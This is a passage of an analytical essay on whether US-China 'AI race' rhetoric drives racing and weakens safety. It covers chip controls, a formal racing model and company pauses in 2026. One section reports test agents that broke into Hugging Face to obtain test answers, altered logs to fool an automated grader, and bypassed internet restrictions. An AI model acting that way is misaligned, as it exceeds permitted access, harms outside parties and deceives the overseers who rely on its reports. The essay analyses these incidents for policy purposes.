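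Futerman thought that what Aschenbrenner, a 23-year-old with an investment firm, wrote mattered because groups of experts had shaped earlier securitisations. Aschenbrenner compared his own circle to Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, three physicists who helped to create nuclear weapons. Szilard and Oppenheimer later tried and failed to make the world safer from the bomb. Teller spent decades calling for more powerful weapons, and in the 1980s he helped persuade American officials of false claims about Soviet capabilities. People from the AI safety community already held influential posts in 2024. Jason Matheny ran RAND, and Paul Christiano worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

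Two comments below Futerman's post are slight evidence that the essays changed minds. One reader, Phib, wrote that *Situational Awareness* had moved them strongly towards seeing national security as the most likely path to success, and that Futerman's reply had left them "a little chastened". Another, jacobjacob, agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts and was making plans based on them, but still felt that he had deliberately written the essays to create a narrative. Comments from two members of an online forum are not evidence that the essays influenced a government.

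Futerman also saw a problem with Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. Government officials would have to believe that getting ahead in AI was a matter of national survival in order to build the lead. They would then have to stop believing this, or at least act as if they had, before they would give up any of the lead for safety. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain what would change their minds, and a secret government project would make this harder by shutting out many of the people likely to argue for a pause.

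Another of Futerman's arguments has held up less well. He reasoned that if AGI cost ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner expected, only an enormous government project could build it, and no government would fund one unless first persuaded that the nation was in danger. Without such talk, AGI would take much longer to arrive, and states would give up little by agreeing to a pause. But American companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres without a government project. They seem willing to spend without fear of China, although they find that fear useful in Washington.

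### The missile gap and the German bomb

Futerman cites only two historical cases as evidence that governments can race against nobody. He mentions both in one sentence and takes them from a 2022 article by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl.

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles and that the United States was ahead. The United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had roughly caught up.

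This case fits the first two steps well, and perhaps the third. But the Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so nobody can say how much of the later expansion American alarm caused. Khrushchev had also boasted about Soviet missiles, so the weaker side contributed to the talk of a race. Better intelligence corrected the mistake within a few years, but it did not stop the programme that the mistake had helped to justify.

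The atomic bomb is a different kind of case. The scientists who urged the United States to build it feared that Nazi Germany would get there first, which was reasonable in 1939. As an essayist for the Lowy Institute notes, the Second World War would surely have ended differently if Germany had succeeded. But by 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, and by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that it didn't have one. The United States kept working on its own bomb and tested it in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

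Futerman cites the Manhattan Project as an example of a government that believes it is in a race when it isn't. That description fits only until late 1944. After that, those in charge had good evidence that the race was over, but they still had a war to fight against Japan. The case is better evidence for his claim about leads. The United States was years ahead of everyone and its original reason for hurrying was gone, yet almost nobody proposed using the time to slow down. Joseph Rotblat is remembered as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

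What happened next is closer to the loop that the critics describe. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Americans had built theirs because they feared a German bomb, and they set off a race with the Soviet Union. But Stalin was responding to a weapon that had destroyed two cities, rather than to talk of a race. His spies had also told him about the American project years earlier, and Soviet work had begun during the war. The case therefore supports the narrower claim that building the technology can start a race. We also can't learn from it how often talk of a race has died away without consequences, which historians have less reason to write about.

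### Incentives or narratives?

Stephen Clare, who has studied the risk of war between great powers, replied to Futerman two days after the post appeared. He objected that Futerman treated national security and the safety of humanity as stories to choose between, without considering states' incentives. Aschenbrenner had argued that any treaty would be unstable because each side would gain so much by breaking it. If so, a government that understood superintelligence would race regardless of how anyone described it. Clare also thought Futerman had been unfair to Aschenbrenner, who cared about national security as a means of protecting humanity's future. To answer Aschenbrenner, Futerman would have to show that Aschenbrenner's claims about cooperation and American leadership were wrong, rather than complain about the narrative.

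Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage on treaties, but replied that whether an agreement is unstable depends on how one thinks states behave. Under defensive realism, which holds that states mainly want security and don't seek to dominate others, they might settle into a stable pattern of restraint. If powerful people insist that no agreement can last, they may also keep anyone from trying to reach one. On Aschenbrenner's motives, Futerman said that treating AI as a national security issue for the sake of humanity would have the same effects as doing so for the sake of the nation.

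Futerman also conceded that his argument should not convince a reader who is confident that cooperation is very difficult, that alignment is fairly easy and that an American lead would produce the best future. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was "far too dismissive of international cooperation" and that securitisation often raises risks. But he said Futerman still had to weigh those risks against those of the alternative. If governments tried to cooperate and the agreement broke down, dangerous AI might spread to more countries, or authoritarian governments might entrench themselves. Futerman had not made that comparison, and he described his essay as far from a full defence of slowing down.

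Incentives and narratives are harder to separate than Clare's objection suggests. A government's incentive to race depends on what it thinks superintelligence could do, how soon it might arrive and how close its rival is. Officials can count missiles from a satellite, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues point out, "escapes easy counting", and the available measures of its abilities are often wrong. When officials can't observe these things themselves, they have to rely on what others tell them, and an essay that claims to have the answers can change what seems to be in the national interest.

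That makes Futerman's argument most persuasive for the early years of a technology. If AI systems become so powerful that every government can see what they do, essayists will have less influence over what governments want. Clare's view would then be closer to the truth, although the early talk might already have shaped the programmes under way by then.

### American policy and the chip controls

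The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, so there has been time to see whether race talk produced policies and whether China responded to them.

The American half of the loop is fairly well documented. In 2021 a congressional commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer reports that Matheny, who had served on the commission and once researched existential risk at Oxford, was among those who later did key work on the controls. Axios reporters later wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to the subject of China.

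AGI's role in this is less certain. The controls appeared a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer reports that ideas about a sudden and decisive AGI spread through the administration after ChatGPT's release. Worry about AGI may have influenced some officials earlier, but the first controls seem to owe more to the older and broader fear of losing to China in technology. The essays of 2024 came too late to have caused them.

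The Trump administration has been a less consistent participant in the race. It talks constantly about a race, but its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to use American technology. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. That inference is reasonable, because a government that thought the first country to reach AGI would rule the world wouldn't let its rival buy the chips needed to build it.

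China responded to the controls mostly by trying to do without American chips. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who researches China's AI strategy, describe the Party's July 2024 resolution on reform as partly a plan for overcoming technological "chokepoints". In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China had to master core technologies such as high-end chips and basic software (Abiri). The controls very likely made this more urgent, but China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and needs one for phones, cars and weapons as well as AI. A country that makes its own advanced chips would find it easier to join an AGI race later. That is a real drawback of the controls, though not every new chip factory is a step towards AGI.

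The controls may have done more harm to cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that, according to American experts, the controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance. The United States also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign organisations, and the international network of AI safety institutes left Chinese institutions out. If the two governments ever want to agree on limits, they will have fewer people who know and trust each other. The loop could do this damage without making China race at all.

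Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, criticised the idea of a winnable AI arms race in a January 2025 article with Alvin Graylin. Later that year, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argued that policymakers and most think tanks in Washington had come to believe that whoever reaches AGI first wins, and that this belief raised the risk of a conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. In the summer of 2024, Grace Werner had written in Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously. A country that can't buy the chips it needs to catch up may prefer sabotage or force to a race it expects to lose, so American rhetoric could do harm even without a Chinese crash programme.

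### Shanghai, July 2025

The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, as officials and researchers were gathering in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. The plan's first line says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was in Shanghai at the time. She told Transformer that at one meeting a Chinese participant had said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

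This is almost exactly what the theory predicts, because the American announcement weakened the Chinese advocates of restraint by giving their opponents an argument. But it is one unnamed person's remark, reported by an American who was already critical of the race narrative. A Chinese expert speaking to a foreign visitor might also prefer to blame Washington for a domestic defeat. Showing that the plan had changed Chinese policy would require finding a safety measure that officials delayed or weakened after July 2025, citing the American plan as their reason.

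The Chinese government's public response was conciliatory. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for AI governance that called for "global solidarity" and common technical standards. Li had something to gain, since a rival's talk of dominance made it easier for China to look responsible. Still, it is somewhat awkward for a government to promise cooperation abroad while rallying its own people for a race.

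The last step of the loop, in which Americans take China's response as proof of a race, hardly seems to require that China be racing. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated R1 as proof of a close race, though DeepSeek's founder had been pursuing AGI for his own reasons. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs a Meta-funded advocacy group, responded that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers who called for regulation were "walking right into it". If people can read both a good Chinese model and a Chinese appeal for caution as signs of hostility, almost nothing China does could persuade them that there isn't a race.

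### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a judgement that Rendall and colleagues quote with approval. By "fiction" he meant the claim about China. He still calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. This is why he finds the fiction so dangerous. If such an advantage might be possible, a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain it could do something desperate.

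Evidence that China isn't racing also weakens his claim that race talk makes it race, a tension that he and other critics haven't fully resolved. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that there have been "no signs" of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI, which is good evidence that the American story was false. But American officials and executives have talked about an AI race since 2017, and the chip controls have been in force since 2022. If the talk and the controls readily provoke a Chinese race, it should have begun by now.

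The two claims can both be true if the effect is slow, or if it depends on something that hasn't happened yet, such as Chinese leaders coming to believe AGI is near. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers are still unconvinced of this. But a prediction with no deadline is hard to refute, so critics would make a stronger case if they said what they expected to see in Beijing and by when.

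Some later evidence points the other way. In October 2025, NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Neither fact shows that American policy was the cause, since a company that saw OpenAI's value rise sharply had a commercial reason to adopt the same goal.

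Commercial rivalry has produced the clearest example of each side reacting to the other. Chinese companies released open models that anyone could use and adapt, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the success of these models prompted American companies, including OpenAI, to change their policies on openness. But this is a contest for users, and they argue that the real race to AGI is among American companies, which use fear of a Chinese rival to justify it. On that account, the narrative has already helped speed up American laboratories, without China having to join the race.

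## How would racing make AI less safe?

Max Tegmark thought it was dangerous for American laboratories to speed up, whether or not China did the same. In *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 answer to Amodei's entente strategy, he argued that a country racing towards AGI would probably build it before anyone knew how to control it, and would then lose along with its rivals. He based this argument on American self-interest and said it should persuade people whatever they thought of the two governments.

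### The suicide race

Tegmark believed people were closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it, so the exact date of its arrival hardly mattered. Engineers had built thinking machines without understanding the brain, just as they had built aeroplanes before they could build a mechanical bird. Most of what companies called alignment was training language models not to say harmful things, which might leave the models' underlying goals unchanged. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such combinations was still primitive.

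He then claimed that an American sprint "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He offered no evidence about Beijing, and China's response to the chip controls only weakly supports his prediction of a Chinese sprint. But part of his argument doesn't depend on that prediction. American companies competing with one another could also cut corners on safety, and a single company in a hurry could reach AGI before it had worked out how to control it.

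A country that hurries in what Tegmark called a suicide race only brings on disaster for both sides. This differs from an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, so a country has reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is ahead.

This reasoning is weaker if control is unlikely rather than impossible. Suppose that whoever builds AGI first has a one in ten chance of keeping control of it. An American who is certain that China will build AGI anyway should still want the US to build it first, because they would prefer a one in ten chance of a controlled American AGI to the same chance of a controlled Chinese one. Racing is a mistake if holding back gives a good enough chance that nobody builds AGI, or if hurrying makes the odds of control much worse. Tegmark's argument therefore depends on the China scholars more than his essay suggests.

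One reader commented below the essay that the real disagreement was over which is more likely, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that Amodei gave lasting authoritarianism 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it. The two risks are linked, because a dictator can use a superintelligence to stay in power only if someone can control it. A person who sees an 80 percent chance of losing control can therefore give that kind of dictatorship at most a 20 percent chance. If Tegmark and Amodei estimate these odds differently, they could agree about what a Chinese victory would be like and still disagree about racing.

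Tegmark challenged his opponents to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He added that any company claiming to have a secret plan was lying, because a company with a real plan would share it so that its competitors could control their machines if they won the race. That goes too far, because a method of control might also make a model more useful, which would give its inventor a commercial reason to hide it.

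### Tool AI

Tegmark proposed going "full steam ahead" with what he called tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples included medical research, self-driving cars and better energy technology. Each country would set binding safety standards, as most already do for drugs and aircraft, with few rules for low-risk tools and strict ones for dangerous tools.

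Companies would have to quantify the risk of the most dangerous systems. Tegmark pointed out that the failure rate of jet engines is below 0.0001 percent per hour, and that regulators want a similar figure for the yearly risk of a reactor meltdown. Nobody could give such a guarantee for AGI, so no company could release it. He would also apply the standards to developing AGI that might prove uncontrollable, as governments do with experiments that could start a pandemic. Companies would then have a strong financial reason to work out how to control AGI.

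Tegmark expected the United States and China to adopt standards separately, out of self-interest, and to harmonise them later. They could then press other countries to follow. This plan doesn't need to begin with a treaty, which Aschenbrenner had dismissed as fanciful. But China's leaders would have an interest in adopting standards only if they shared Tegmark's view of AGI. If they didn't, American standards would protect Americans only from American AGI.

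Tool AI is also controllable by definition, so under the proposal regulators would have the hard job of deciding which systems qualify. A coding assistant might pass every test and still help someone write an AGI. The comparison with jet engines is difficult to apply, too. Engineers know how often engines fail because airlines have flown them for many millions of hours, but a superhuman system might cause a catastrophe the first time it failed. A regulator who insisted on a numerical failure rate would in practice be banning AGI, perhaps for decades. Tegmark was willing to accept that because he thought tool AI could provide most of the benefits in the meantime.

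Tegmark repeated the argument on 20 November 2024, the day after the USCC recommended its AGI programme. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), a statement he issued as president of the Future of Life Institute, he warned that AGI would set off an intelligence explosion like the one Aschenbrenner expected, improving and copying itself at "a terrifying rate". He considered the programme a threat to national security because competitors would have no time to solve the problem of control and would have strong reasons to hand more decisions to the machines.

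Tegmark was less convincing when he accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. The commission hardly discussed AGI outside its recommendation, so carelessness is a better explanation. He also said that promoting AGI as good for security contradicted a scientific consensus, and cited a 2023 warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed. But many researchers took the danger seriously without thinking extinction was likely. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) cites a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. That is far more risk than anyone accepts from a jet engine, which supports the case for standards, but it is far too low to show that everyone is bound to lose the race.

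### Bengio's answer to the fear of China

Yoshua Bengio, who was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety at the time, took the fear of losing to China more seriously than Tegmark did. He believed that democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies. He worried that AGI could keep autocrats in power, or even bring about an autocratic world government, and accepted that future AI might provide weapons for a first strike. He called the situation "a tragic dilemma". But he wrote that if humanity lost control of a superintelligence, it would no longer matter which political system anyone preferred.

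Bengio concluded that each government had a reason to help the other avoid accidents, since a rogue superintelligence could harm people in both countries. They could work together on safety research, particularly research that didn't make AI more capable. He also argued that a country didn't have to choose between capabilities and safety, because there was enough money for both if serious work on safety began at once.

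Safety work takes time as well as money. Even a company with a generous safety budget may have to hold back a model until its researchers have finished, and the delay could let a close rival get ahead. Bengio seems to have recognized this problem. He feared that if AGI was close and no one had found a safe way to build it, leaders would worry more about an adversary's supremacy, a danger familiar from centuries of war, than about a loss of control, which they would regard as speculative.

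### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modeled this pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

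Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then roughly its chance of success. If the rival lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to cut its safety and overtake the leader as long as

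*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by enmity (*d*/*e*), or to complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk drops to 40 percent. The rival could then win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but its expected payoff would be 0.3, the same as from letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5), so it would gain nothing.

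The number of teams and what they know also affect the risk. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where capability ranges from 0 to 2, so the greatest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
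| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams are dangerous mainly because they make a close contest more likely. With two teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is two thirds of a point, but with five it is only one third. (There is an exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is then less likely to win.)

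Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a clear reason to drop precautions, while a team that doesn't know where anyone stands can't tell whether dropping them would help. This makes it risky for competitors to publish how capable their systems are. But they note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that any agreement to slow down would need.

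The percentages are not forecasts, but illustrations of how the pressure works. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the first AI matters, that every team has the same enmity and the same view of the risks, and that more safety always means less speed, at a fixed rate. In their model, each team chooses its safety level once, and no regulator can overrule it. In real companies, some safety work also makes products more reliable and easier to sell, which would weaken the trade-off.

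In the model, a team can always achieve complete safety by working more slowly, but Tegmark doubted that anyone could achieve it at all. The model therefore supports his claim that rivals will cut corners, but not his claim that everyone must lose. It also points to a tension in his argument. If governments agreed with him that losing control would be far worse than a rival's victory, their enmity would be low and they would cut few corners. At an enmity of 0.1, a lead of only 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. Teams in the model take great risks when they dread losing almost as much as they dread a catastrophe, and talk of a struggle for the survival of the free world encourages that dread.

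### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of a year or two so that the United States could use some of it for safety. The model partly supports him, because the leader's safety rises with its lead, *d*, and a leader far enough ahead takes every precaution. Critics who say that racing always makes AI more dangerous ignore this. A country that could pull well ahead without alarming anyone would be safer than one with a rival close behind.

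But efforts to gain a lead can also increase enmity. Suppose enmity starts at 0.5 and the lead at 0.3, which gives a 40 percent risk of disaster. The leader then cuts off its rival's supply of chips, which widens the lead to 0.4 but raises enmity to 0.8. The safety level falls to 0.5, and the risk rises to 50 percent. Whether export controls make AI safer therefore depends on how much they slow the rival and how much enmity they cause, and nobody has measured both.

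The leader in the model also uses its whole lead for safety because the model includes no other use for it. A real company could use the time to win customers or get further ahead, and a government could use it to develop weapons. Futerman had already asked why officials who had treated the lead as a matter of national survival would agree to give any of it up.

In a 2026 policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic argued that closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping Chinese firms from copying American models could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, according to gu-log (2026), a website that summarised the paper. The lead would give them time to set norms for AI and more leverage in talks with Chinese experts about safety. The Decoder reports that the paper cites an estimate of Huawei's total computing capacity at four percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two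 percent in 2027. But the same article says that Chinese laboratories remained close to the frontier. If such a large advantage in chips had not produced a comfortable lead in models by 2026, counting on one by 2028 is optimistic.

In the formula, *d* is the leader's distance from its nearest competitor in any country. If both are American, slowing China down doesn't give the leader any more room for safety. After DeepSeek's rise, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that one Chinese company now could too. By that count, an American laboratory's closest competitor was more likely to be another American one than DeepSeek.

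### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the model makes a similar choice, taking fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. The change is some of the clearest evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment. Anthropic made it openly, and the company's founders had wanted firms to compete on safety.

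In July, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents while testing an unreleased model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes how the agents began communicating through a shared software repository and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the test answers. They also altered records of their actions to fool the automated grader.

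OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider halt to training and other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

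These pauses are some evidence against the claim that companies in a close race can't risk stopping. Each company held back some of its work without waiting for China or for a binding agreement among its American rivals. But the pauses came after agents had attacked outsiders or escaped restrictions, and the completed ones lasted only weeks. They show that a visible failure can lead a company to pause briefly despite competition. Tegmark and Bengio were asking for precautions against dangers that hadn't yet appeared, which are harder to justify to investors.

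The Hugging Face attack supports Tegmark's belief that AI systems are becoming capable faster than people are learning to control them. It is weaker evidence that racing makes the problem worse, because a company with no rivals could have made the same mistakes. Blaming competition would require knowing which precautions OpenAI rejected because they took too long.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

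In 2024, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly. In January 2026, Semafor reported that he was still arguing that they had to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he thought the speed itself had become a problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One reason he gives is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other is that the Hugging Face attack convinced him that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage, possibly by taking over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

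Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that Amodei wants an antitrust exemption for the companies' agreement, and sets out four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

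Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models provide plenty of useful evidence, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, time gained close to AGI is more useful than time gained early, which supports Aschenbrenner's idea of saving a lead for the most dangerous period. But governments can also use the time. Bengio pointed out in 2024 that laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, and governments could have started on those with the models of 2023.

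In the 2013 model, each team has to choose its precautions without being able to rely on anyone else's. The outside evaluators address this weakness, because companies that could verify one another's safety practices could agree to take more precautions together. But the evaluators would need to keep what they learned about capabilities confidential, or they might reveal to a company that a rival was about to catch up.

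Evaluators would also have to be independent. The American Conservative objects that METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic, and his wife, Amodei's sister, is the company's president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A company under pressure to release a model may prefer an evaluator that doesn't cause delays, so it matters who appoints and pays evaluators. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI's self-improvement among the principles for legislation in a follow-up essay by Amodei. A law could let someone other than the companies choose the evaluators.

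### China or American rivals?

Amodei blames "commercial incentives" for the race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees, describing a handful of technology companies racing for market share and investors' money. He also points out that Anthropic was winning. It was preparing to go public and had told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The American Conservative is harsher, arguing that the proposed rules would burden new companies and turn the established ones into a cartel. A company in a strong position would gain from a joint slowdown that kept its rivals behind it, though this doesn't make its warning false.

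The order of Amodei's steps also suggests that rivalry among American companies is the more immediate problem. He wants American and allied companies to coordinate before any agreement with China, and he favours regulation because it would cover American companies that refused to slow down voluntarily. American companies would have little reason to race one another if they were driven only by fear of China.

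Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. He therefore asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

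The New Indian Express criticises Amodei's call for chip controls using a newer model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind it sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, this outcome disappears when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting that country's chip supply isn't enough to prevent it. If that is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Chinese officials could do more for safety than another round of export controls. By the newspaper's count, Amodei writes three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing such evidence.

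Chinese companies also compete with American ones for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have moved to cheaper Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. China Daily, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back this competition. The competition could put pressure on an American company even if Beijing had no interest in AGI, much as a cheaper American rival would.

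Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. Anthropic's policy paper is less reassuring about the Chinese laboratories, but both accounts are consistent with American companies being each other's closest competitors. The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that the daily pressure on safety comes mainly from domestic rivalry, while China limits how far American companies could slow down together and gives politicians a reason to oppose a joint slowdown. An antitrust exemption that let the leading American companies agree to slow down would help test this. If they still didn't agree to do so while their lead over China remained large, it would be hard to attribute that to Chinese competition.

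## Could any country win a race to superintelligence?

If American companies agreed to slow down together, the United States would still have to decide whether to race China. Aschenbrenner and Amodei thought winning such a race would make democracies safer. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that even the winner would be worse off than if nobody had raced. Corin Katzke worked at the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman had already written *Against Aschenbrenner*. They dated the paper December 2024 and publicised it on 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1.

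Their argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments know this, and care above all about their state's survival.
3. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence will therefore treat the project as a threat to its existence, and may attack it or steal from it.
4. A machine that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race makes that more likely.
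5. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the machine would have overwhelming power over their own country too.
6. So both states would be better off if neither tried to build it.

Katzke and Futerman take the first two steps from the case for racing, without defending them, and ask what else follows. Their argument is therefore a problem for Aschenbrenner, but someone who wants a lead in AI for economic reasons can ignore it.

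They have an extreme military advantage in mind. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden jump in power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere while it was under way. The jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which protects a country by making war too destructive even for an enemy that would win. This is why they write about superintelligence rather than AGI. AGI might strengthen a country by spreading through its economy, as Ding expects, in which case the country that built it first might gain no military advantage.

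### Would a rival attack?

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have reason to see an American project as preparation for a first strike. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to remove incentives for a first strike by favouring weapons that could survive one. Chinese strategists also describe a kind of stability that depends on each side remaining vulnerable. A machine that could find every submarine and missile launcher would end that stability.

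China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not answer a limited strike with nuclear weapons. It would have to act before the United States built superintelligence. In one war game about a race to advanced AI, the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack as the United States neared superintelligence, and reject them all. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The Americans might hide their progress, but China could detect so large a project from its power use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Or China might hold off because it still expected to win, but then the race would be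 so close that the Americans had no time to spare for safety. Tighter security could keep Chinese spies from stealing the research that would help China keep up, but that would give China more reason to attack.

History suggests an attack is less likely than this reasoning implies. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. When Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983 meant to make Soviet missiles useless, the Soviet Union protested and planned countermeasures rather than attacking. It had good reason to doubt the defences would work, and China might similarly doubt that an American superintelligence project would succeed.

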